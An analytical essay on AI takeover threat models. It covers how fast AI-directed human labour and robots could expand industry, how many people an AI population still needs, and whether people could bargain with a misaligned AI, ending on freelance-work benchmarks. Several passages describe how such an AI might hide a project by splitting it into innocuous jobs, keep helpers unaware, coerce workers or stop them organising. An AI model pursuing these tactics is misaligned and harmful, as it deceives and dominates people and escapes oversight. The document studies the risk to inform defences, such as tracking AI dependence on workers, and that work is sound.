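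Scott Alexander, another co-author, adds in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the scenario reaches superintelligence inside data centres before it runs into most physical bottlenecks. The question is then how fast full superintelligence, rather than slightly better AIs, could transform an otherwise normal economy. Epoch AI's analysis can't answer that, because it assumes ordinary people manage the expansion.

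Superintelligent management would surely help, but the comparison with a car factory is weak, because a car factory assembles parts and materials from thousands of suppliers and doesn't make more car factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* agrees with *AI 2027* that growth could eventually be very fast, but expects years to pass between the first perfect humanoid robots and the first few million. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That would remove the need to wait for better robot software, but somebody would still have to manufacture the robots.

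Suppose superintelligence produced a good prototype in 2028 and Lee was right about the rest. The world would reach 100 million to a billion robots between 2038 and 2048, and the AI would depend on people for 10 to 20 years instead of two. The delay wouldn't change when the AI gained control, because it did so without robots. But it would have to keep people's cooperation for much longer, through elections, changes of leadership and investigations, and any of these could expose it while people could still stop working for it.

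## The industrial explosion: AI-directed human labour before robot factories

An AI that depends on people for physical work could still change how much they get done by telling them what to do. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar treat this as the first stage of an *industrial explosion*, in which production speeds up because factories and robots make more factories and robots. They set out the idea in May 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, in a note they called rough and shared to start a discussion.

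### Three stages

In the first stage, *AI-directed human labour*, people do manual work on an AI's moment-to-moment instructions. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI follow what they are doing and advise each of them. The AI could also use this data to improve a factory's layout or to coordinate scattered teams on a large project.

In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the people, until factories can produce more factories without human help. The factories can do this as a network, each making parts for the others' machines, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to be the fastest because small things take less time to build, much as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

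AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs better AI but not better machinery. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to master cognitive work before physical work. The most important cognitive tasks, such as AI research, are less varied than physical tasks, and people produce plenty of documents that show how they do them, whereas recording physical work is expensive.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the physical stages to move more slowly once those stages begin. They estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI as soon as it finishes training, but somebody has to build each robot. They also wrote that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A reader pointed out that chip data since 2008 suggested a doubling time closer to four to five years, and one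 of the two agreed, so the faster pace they expect for AI depends more on algorithms than they first thought.

The stages might not happen in this order everywhere. Another reader of Forethought's note pointed out that better AI could control cars and drones that already exist, and the same might be true of general-purpose robots if companies sell enough of them early. Davidson acknowledged that AI might also skip robots and go straight to nanotechnology or a similar technology based on biology.

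### Ten times the output from human hands

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots replace people. In their estimate, each worker becomes about twice as productive, better organisation makes firms about three times as productive, and displaced office workers double the number of people doing manual work. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which they round down to 10.

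The figure for workers comes from studies of how much output varies among people in the same, mostly manual, job. In one study, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Assuming productivity follows a bell curve, Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate to three standard deviations, which gives 1.6 times the average. A second study gives 1.9. AI would therefore have to bring ordinary workers up to a level that, on a bell curve, only about one in 740 reaches. In the comments on Forethought's note, Davidson conceded that instruction alone might not do this. Manual skill takes practice, and people would get less practice at any one task if the AI kept redesigning the process.

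Assuming a bell curve could also make the estimate too low. David Manheim, another reader, suspected that a few workers are far more productive than the rest, though Benjamin Todd replied that studies mostly find this in elite office jobs. The gains might be larger in poor countries, where an AI could help inexperienced workers adopt methods that are routine elsewhere. Bad roads and unreliable institutions would still hold those workers back.

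The threefold gain from better organisation looks much too large. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, examined the same kind of gap in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap reflects things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management, research and worker education. The rest comes from location, pricing strategy and measurement error. Closing a third of the gap would raise the average plant's output by roughly 15%.

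Davidson and Hadshar aim for firms two standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 2%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But in their own sources, such firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average, and they don't deduct the part of the gap that AI can't close. They may also count some gains twice, since well-run firms tend to have better workers.

Doubling the manual workforce would be difficult too. Epoch AI estimates that people could do 34% of the tasks in American jobs remotely. If everyone doing those tasks switched to in-person work, the other 66% of the workforce would grow to about 1.5 times its size, or about 1.26 times if only half switched. Doubling would be easier if the newcomers all went into factories and construction, rather than into nursing or retail. But worldwide, manual workers already far outnumber office workers, and some displaced workers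 would rather live on benefits than take a factory job.

More cautious figures for all three factors give a much smaller total:

| Source of the gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious range |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.5–1.9 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.15–1.7 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.25–1.5 |
| All three multiplied | 12, rounded to 10 | About 2–5 |

Equipment could limit even this. Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so better workers would not add much to their output. A commenter on Forethought's note raised this problem. He doubted that the world could make ten times as much of everything, but thought the value of output could rise tenfold if factories switched from products such as cars to more valuable ones such as robots. He also saw more room for improvement in repair and maintenance. The ability to switch production would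 matter to an AI with a particular goal, because it would need more of certain things rather than more of everything.

### If AI does only the remote work

Epoch AI asked how much the American economy would grow if AI did all the remote work and none of the physical work. The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. Let R be the amount of remote work and N the amount of in-person work, each as a multiple of today's level. Output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

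Output = (0.34 × R^ρ + 0.66 × N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Epoch assumes that AI multiplies R by between 100 and 1,000 and that half of the displaced workers take up in-person tasks, which raises N to about 1.26. In the pessimistic scenario, σ is 0.5, a value economists often use for how well other goods can replace food. The remote term then almost disappears, and output is about 1.26 ÷ 0.66, or 1.9 times today's level. Adding more AIs barely raises output further, because the number of people available for in-person tasks is limited. In the optimistic scenario, σ is 10 and output grows more than tenfold.

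Epoch's author thinks the optimistic scenario is more likely, partly because of the pandemic. About a third of American workers went remote in 2020, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Although this is good evidence that office workers can work from home, it is weak evidence that their work can replace bricklaying. Epoch replies to a similar objection that if more jobs can be done remotely than it seems, AI could take over more of the economy. Epoch also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most fall between 1 and 3, and the true value may be nearer 4 because researchers tend to publish the lower estimates. These estimates come from ordinary changes in the workforce, so they may not hold when one kind of labour grows a hundredfold.

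Even if Epoch is right about the size of the economy, much of the growth might not be physical. National output includes software, films and financial advice, so it could rise tenfold without anyone building ten times as many power stations.

### How fast robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar expect the gains from AI direction to run out because people can only work so efficiently. Robots, however, could keep multiplying. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought's note gives two rough estimates of the doubling time if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies and no other technology improved.

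One estimate starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of factories, machines and other physical capital. If all of that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and about half the cost of making capital is human labour, but automated factories could run all night. Davidson and Hadshar think these factors roughly cancel out. They add that better management by AI might cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

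That last correction relies on the same reasoning as the tenfold estimate, but more cautious figures don't change the result much. If workers improve by a factor of 1.5 and organisations by 1.15, the doubling time is about 14 months.

The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is normally spread over perhaps ten years of production. If robots had to double in two years, the cost of new factories would have to be spread over two years instead of ten, making that part of each robot's cost five times higher. Factories also cost more to build in a hurry. These corrections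 lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar then halve it, supposing that half the cost of building a robot is human thinking that AI could do almost free. They trust this method less than the first.

Both methods assume that the robot economy reinvests everything it makes. Davidson noted in the comments that people consume about 80% of output today, and that doubling would take five times as long if this continued. The note gives a doubling time of around a year in its main text and a few years in its appendix. The longer figure seems safer, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years to double when demand for them was high.

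### Binder's calculation

In AI Frontiers in August 2026, Binder argued that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, without new science and without AI more intelligent than people. He used the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Machinery makers buy steel, for example, and steelmakers buy electricity. Other tables record the equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. From these, Binder used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. Ordinary economies can't grow this fast because they can't manufacture workers for the new factories.

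The full calculation is in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Binder gives growth rates, which correspond to these doubling times:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
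| Equipment and buildings take time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Binder assumes cheaper robots than Davidson and Hadshar do. A $30,000 robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. The economy takes far longer to double because it also needs mines, power stations and machine tools. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's working hours rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

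The economy would not start doubling every year immediately, because it now makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long the shift to machinery would take. Binder uses energy production as a measure of the economy's overall size and finds that energy production could not double in the first two years after full automation. Under realistic assumptions about saving and construction times, the first doubling would take four to five years and the second about half as long. If factories ran day and night, the number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

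The calculation is better at showing what production would allow than at predicting what would happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* wondered whether the world could double its most advanced chip production every year, though he still expected fairly fast growth.

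Growth might also accelerate. If production gets cheaper with experience, as it has in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If that takes three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles once a year, it would grow eightfold in the first three years and eightfold again in the next 18 months. Davidson and Hadshar think days or weeks is a reasonable guess at the shortest doubling time robots could eventually reach, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

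Power could slow this down. As Binder explains in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy that runs on solar panels can't grow faster than its supply of panels, and each panel adds no net energy until it has produced as much as it took to make. This takes today's panels one to four years, though better technology could shorten that. Little public work exists on such questions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* could name only one public attempt to design future technology around explicit assumptions about AI labour, Binder's design for a simple solar power system.

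### What AI-directed people could build for a takeover

Davidson and Hadshar warn in their Forethought note that a faster industrial explosion could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure that AI controls. They don't specify the stage at which it would have to be built. If it had to be the second stage, robot factories, and the AI needed tens of millions of robots, then by Binder's figures the takeover would come at least a few years after full automation became possible. But people already build data centres, power stations, drones and missiles, and they can build quickly. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, although most factories take a year or two.

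People would also supply most of the physical labour for years. In the fourth year of Binder's transition, there would be 20 million robots. If they worked around the clock at human speed, they would match about 88 million full-time employees, less than 2% of Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age. Making those people 2% more productive would add about as much labour as all the robots. By the eighth year, 300 million robots would match about 1.3 billion employees, or about a quarter of the working-age population. Even if AI direction only doubled people's output, it would add more labour than robots could for most of that time.

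However, an AI also needs control of what people build, and a large workforce doesn't guarantee that. People could staff a factory that made drones for the AI, which it could then control through their software. But a power station with human operators would run only while they came to work. AI-directed labour could therefore bring forward a takeover that needs new equipment, but not the date when AI can do without people.

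Directing people at work would also help an AI hide what it was doing. Employees would get used to following its instructions while seeing only their own part of a project, so the AI could split a suspicious project into ordinary-looking jobs. Suppliers, inspectors and foremen might still notice, especially if the project was large, and the cameras the AI used to direct the work would leave a record of it.

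Regulation would slow down both honest and secret projects, and the fastest estimates leave it out. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder assumes that AI eliminates the time spent on permits and administration. A critic of Forethought's note wrote that a new mine typically takes over a decade to go from exploration to a feasibility study, another 1.8 years for planning and permits, and another 2.6 years to build and start production. Davidson replied that an economy with long waits could build more mines at once. If robots doubled every year and mines took three years, each round of building would have to multiply the number of mines by eight. Building more mines at once would keep up the pace later, but it wouldn't shorten the first wait, which would be as long for AI-directed workers as for robots.

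People would also need time to adapt. An AI would have to learn each factory's unwritten rules, such as which machine needs a screw tightened before every shift. Some firms would refuse to share trade secrets with another company's AI, and governments might restrict AI direction to protect jobs. Workers might refuse to wear cameras all day, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that higher productivity could mean less freedom. Davidson expects the gains from AI direction to take years to spread.

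In AI Frontiers, Binder argues that regulation would delay an industrial explosion but probably not stop it, because any place that banned robots would fall behind its neighbours. The same pressure would apply to AI direction of human workers, which needs much less new machinery. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian governments might have an advantage, and whether one could be first to industrialise with human-level AI without being first to build it. Such a government could order people to follow the AI's instructions and exempt its most important sites from the usual rules. A misaligned AI running those sites could have a large workforce and a steady supply of equipment long before AI direction had spread to the rest of the economy.

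## Self-sufficient AI: how many people an AI population still needs

An AI would still need its human workers, however well it directed them. If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop because nobody would be running the power stations, whereas a self-sufficient AI population would keep running. An AI population between these extremes depends on some number of people, and that number affects how easily a misaligned AI could take control and keep it.

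### What AI would have to do for itself

To be self-sufficient in the sense Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence, AIs would need to control the mines, factories and power stations that supply their data centres, and to have enough robots to run them.

The AIs would first have to stay switched on. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that data centres draw electricity from a grid that people operate, and that countless parts of that grid can break. The chips last about five to seven years. If a data centre's chips lasted six years and were evenly spread in age, a sixth would wear out every year.

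Replacing the chips would be much harder than mending a power line. Making chips can take more than a thousand steps and, for some designs, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Even with people doing the work, a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

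The AIs would not have to copy today's supply chain exactly. Companies designed it to make chips cheaply, but an AI might accept slow, wasteful machines if they were easier to build. Electron-beam lithography, for example, can draw very fine circuits but is too slow for mass production. An AI with plenty of space could run many of these machines side by side. It would still need electricity while it built them, and a grid without operators might fail within days.

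Cotra expects that AIs could multiply for a while without new hardware, by making their code more efficient or training smaller versions of themselves. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up buildings to house them. If they kept growing, they would run short of some materials and have to find substitutes, and they might also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry. Cotra thinks all this would require science far beyond today's.

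Cotra's definition depends on what companies have automated as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to run a power station through robots, but if people were still doing that job when they died, it might not have enough robots to take over in time. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. But she expects a confusing period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

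### Why Cotra and Lee disagree by decades

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Timothy B. Lee, debating her in Asterisk, put the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree much less about AI's cognitive abilities than these numbers suggest. Cotra recalled that Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He expected AI to lack enough bodies to do the physical work. If people could do that work, most of his reasons for expecting a long wait would no longer apply.

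Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet because the AI that controls them is not good enough. Manufacturers already make them by the thousand, so a better AI might be able to use many existing robots. She thinks self-driving cars were also limited more by their software than by the vehicles.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are bad too, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, but this is much harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't even have sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels. She also gave the usual reply that robots could rely on other senses, much as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with radar and lasers. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most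 tasks, though people might have to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

His argument about repair is stronger. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. How much this matters depends on how much work each repair takes. If every robot broke down once a week and each repair took five hours of robot labour, repairs would use only about 3% of the robots' time, but if each repair took a full week of labour, the robots would have no time for anything else.

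Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. He visited it six years before the debate and expected its robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though the hardware didn't seem to need a breakthrough. Lee suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits held it back, but he doesn't know. Lunch delivery is a poor guide to industries with more money at stake. AI companies, for example, want more chips than manufacturers can supply and would pay a great deal for robots that helped make them.

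Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if robots had good bodies and their production was doubling every year. He agreed that production and costs become fairly predictable once manufacturing takes off, but said that reliability does not. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to predict when the software would reach 99.99%.

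They also disagreed about *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing but leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this work because it would be profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

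Lee wasn't sure how profitable it would be to replace the workers. It would save their wages, but he doubted that it would make a factory run much faster. Cotra answered that it would let manufacturers open more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that manufacturers were short of expertise rather than labour. If he is right, an AI that learned the expertise could expand chip production without robots by telling new workers what to do.

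AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to do without people would be gambling with its own survival unless it first tested its ability to run the whole supply chain, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than a hidden motive. The tests would be a useful warning if the AI had to run them in secret, but companies that were already automating their factories would run the tests for it and regard success as good news.

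Neither forecast comes from a detailed model. Lee bases his on robots spreading more slowly than he expected, and Cotra bases hers on her expectation that AI will be much better at learning new tasks. Cotra also allows for a route without ordinary robots, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work and invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this route might take decades. They largely agree on what would change their minds about robots. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair, and Cotra would expect it later if general-purpose robotics stagnated.

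### People with cameras and earpieces

Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and thinks weaker versions may be more useful to policymakers. She asked Lee about one in which a thousand people keep an AI population going by doing unskilled physical work. The workers wear head-mounted cameras and get instructions from the AI through earpieces, so they don't need to know anything about making chips.

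Lee agreed that something like this would come much earlier, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, and he doubted that they would put up with it.

Cotra imagined millions of robots doing most of the work, with a few thousand people filling the gaps. Almost fully automated factories already have someone who picks things up and puts them down. Lee still thought a few thousand was far too low, because the gaps are all over the world. If the supply chain needs a mineral from Chile, someone has to be at the mine there. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl under buildings to connect cables. When Cotra pressed him, he said he didn't know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

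A rough calculation supports him, at least for a supply chain like today's. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes about four people working 40 hours each. A thousand people could therefore cover only about 240 posts around the clock. Even if an AI forced them to work twice as long, they would cover fewer than 500. To manage with so few workers, it would have to bring its mines, factories and power stations close together, or use a much simpler supply chain.

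Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs and people to do the rest. An AI population would then need fewer people, but only if it stayed the same size. Suppose 30 million people keep today's AIs running. If machines did 99% of their work, 300,000 people would be enough. If the AI population then grew a hundredfold, it would need 30 million again. An AI that wanted to depend on as few people as possible might therefore keep its population small for a while.

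Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI population, but nobody in the debate had counted them. She wants researchers to go through the supply chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes. They would have to decide whether to include the farmers, doctors and teachers who support the supply chain's workers. Chip factory workers need food every day, and if the AIs need such workers for thirty years, someone must also raise the next generation.

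The tens of millions of people needed would be a small share of the working-age population, since even 50 million is only 1% of Karnofsky's 5 billion. Most of the workers who keep AI running already do so for ordinary wages, and probably few of them think of that as their job. A misaligned AI would not have to recruit them, but it would have to stop them from leaving or turning on it once they found out it was in charge.

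Many people already take instructions from software, though Lee is probably right that most people would hate to spend all day obeying a voice in their ear. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where people take items off shelves and pack them as the system directs. An AI that took over the system could send goods anywhere without the workers knowing. Lee found the example interesting, but had trouble seeing how an AI could get from there to taking over the world.

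The size of the workforce affects how hard it would be to control. Controlling a million unwilling people would take something like a government, with police, food supplies and a way to deal with strikes, while a thousand might fit in one guarded compound. Cotra points out that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough.

Even a thousand people would be too many to keep a secret if they all knew it. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the AI, it would have a 37% chance of staying hidden with 100 people and less than a one in 20,000 chance with 1,000. The AI would do much better if most of its helpers didn't know what they were part of, or if it had already won and no longer needed to hide.

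### Extinction takes more than control

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI without robots could kill everyone and die with them, or rule the world by enslaving people. The AI would need machines that could maintain themselves only if it wanted to rule a world without people.

The essay describes how this might happen without nanotechnology or vast superintelligence. An AI gains power in one country through human puppets, has robots build more robots there, and then attacks the rest of the world with engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. The middle stage is the most dangerous for the AI, because other countries could discover the robots and bomb them. The essay's rough guess is that the construction might take about a year. That seems much too short, since the robotic infrastructure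 is also supposed to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and a single chip factory takes at least three years to build.

If the essay is right about what each outcome requires, AI control would not require the long wait for robots that human extinction would. This fits Cotra's view that AIs might rule while still depending on people.

An AI that doesn't care whether it survives is an exception. AI Impacts assumes that an AI with reason to kill everyone has long-term goals, which it could not pursue if its electricity failed a few days later. An AI without such goals might destroy itself along with us, but it would have less reason to seek power.

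Cotra still finds self-sufficiency useful for thinking about near-term takeovers. She wrote that if a model such as Claude Opus 4.7 tried to take over, it would be trying to become less dependent on people, and we could look for signs of that. An AI willing to depend on people for decades would give fewer such signs, and might look like a successful company with many employees.

### Whether people could bargain

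People might be able to bargain with an AI that needs them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson argues that even a superintelligence with no concern for human welfare would often have reason to trade with people, or at least leave them something. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc that people own, then progressively weakens the people's position.

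In the first version of Thompson's scenario, governments can punish the AI for stealing zinc, so it buys the zinc instead. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of what they make. In the third, the AI has no rivals and can take everything. But people who lose everything have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI taxes them instead.

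Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything this year, s what it can take in each later year after doing so, and T what it could collect every year in tax. Let δ be the value it places on something next year, as a fraction of the same thing this year. It prefers to tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40. The AI then prefers to tax if δ is at least 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to pass tests like this easily, because software doesn't grow old and most of its life would lie ahead of it.

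In the last version, the AI has only one chance to take the zinc. People protect themselves by producing just enough for their own use. This leaves no extra zinc to steal, so if the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance to make more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI in need of workers would kill them, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would take over. In most of Thompson's versions, the AI is already too strong for any government to punish, and the argument is about how well it would treat people afterwards. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, and suggests that a patient AI would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. Even if they were healthy, they would have lost control of their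 future.

The protection also weakens as robots improve. Suppose that, in the example above, robots could work the mines after the AI seized them and bring in 35 a year instead of 10. The AI would then tax people only if δ were at least 60 ÷ 65, or about 0.92. If the robots brought in 40 or more, the AI would seize the mines however patient it was. Thompson suggests that people might pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did to them, but they would have to own something that it wanted and couldn't take.

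Greenblatt, however, thinks an impatient AI would gain less from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal, as he writes in his notes for Redwood Research. Thompson warns that training AIs to be short-sighted could backfire, because they would grab whatever they could. Both could be right, since an impatient AI might be safer while people can still stop it and more dangerous once they can't.

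Thompson treats humanity as one player who can threaten to stop work and then do so, but real helpers would be millions of separate people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, examines what happens to people's bargaining power in a model where they and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People have leverage because the AI needs what they supply and because they can impose costs on it if the two sides don't reach an agreement.

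Leaving those costs aside, an AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most the share of its output that it would lose without them. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before AI. If a tenth is also enough to keep them working, trade could leave them better off until the AI could produce 90% of its output alone. After that, it would have no selfish reason to give them that much.

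An AI's dependence on people makes a fair deal possible but doesn't guarantee one. In Mohseni's model, an AI with enough bargaining power can leave people worse off than before, even if it can produce nothing without them. It only has to pay enough to keep them working, and it can make refusal worse by threatening them or by buying up the land and energy they need. A coerced helper who refuses a bad deal might be imprisoned.

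Human helpers who bargain separately get poor terms even if the AI doesn't threaten them. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same work from any of several groups, each group receives only what it would have had with no agreement. A technician who refuses to repair a generator loses a day's pay, and the AI calls another technician. The technicians would have leverage only if they refused together, and an AI that ran their communications and payments would have many ways to prevent that.

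Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a model where AIs compete to multiply. The AIs sometimes break down and need people to restart them. If people restart only the AIs that have helped them, being helpful can be an advantage. But checking which AIs have helped takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so each person is tempted to leave the checking to someone else. If the AIs depend completely on people, they weaken as the number of people falls, so in the model they can't drive humanity to zero. As with Thompson's argument, this protects people from extinction more than from being ruled.

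Helpers who don't know that they are working for a misaligned AI can't bargain with it. They would stay unaware for longer if they ran a power station, which looks the same whoever benefits from the electricity, than if they built weapons. Lee argued in the comments on Understanding AI that even with a trillion dollars and a million remote workers, an AI would struggle to build factories for killer robots. Local officials would want to know what the factory was for, and some of the people it hired would work out what they were making and tell the government. His objection is strong against an AI that has to build its own army, but weaker against one that gets its way through existing armies and companies.

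People can also become dependent on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if hospitals, banks and water companies all rely on it, people may still be able to switch it off but find that doing so causes too much damage. Backup systems, and staff who know how to use them, would make the threat to switch it off more believable.

Workers the AI couldn't replace would be best placed to resist. A strike at power stations could hurt it within days, while one at chip factories would take years to have its full effect because existing chips would keep working. But chip engineers are much harder to replace than most workers. AI Impacts notes that the people who understand each step of chip production are scattered across the world, and an AI would have to win over or coerce all the groups it needed.

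Cameras and earpieces would weaken even the engineers' position. An AI with their knowledge could use these devices to direct anyone able to do the physical work, and the engineers would become as replaceable as everyone else. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is. Cotra's proposed head count would be a good start, but it would also need to record how quickly an AI could replace each group of workers. An AI that needed ten million people but could replace any of them by the next morning might be less vulnerable to them than one that needed a thousand particular engineers.

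## How close AI is to a competent remote worker

An AI that relied on human workers would have to plan their work, find and pay them, and notice when they did it badly. A competent remote worker can do all of this from a computer. AI systems already do some kinds of computer work extremely well, but they can't yet do a skilled person's whole job.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing whether AI can do paid remote work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, data analysis and game development. They total more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each. A few very long projects raise the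 average length, and the median is about 11.5 hours.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human judges compare it with what the paid professional produced. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good.

*Remote Labor Index* reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240, when the RLI came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for the same round of tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so today's best would probably score higher.

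Some of the increase may come from a better test setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 per project. If every attempt had cost that much, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, which is more than the average freelancer charged.

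The failed work often looks good at first. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring. Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was misshapen and had no textures.

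The RLI is harder than the milestone in one respect, because no single freelancer could design jewellery, animate an advertisement and transcribe music. An AI could be dangerous without being able to do any of these. Karnofsky's argument depends on an AI that can plan, earn money and persuade people. One test in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is somewhat closer to that, with tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on it. Mercor works with AI companies and may benefit from interest in its tests, but much of the difference from RLI scores probably comes from the type of work, since spreadsheets and contracts are mostly text, which suits language models better than designing rings and bathrooms.

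### The length of task AI can finish

METR usually gives time horizons, the measure behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, for 50% reliability. To calculate one, it fits a curve to the AI's results on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

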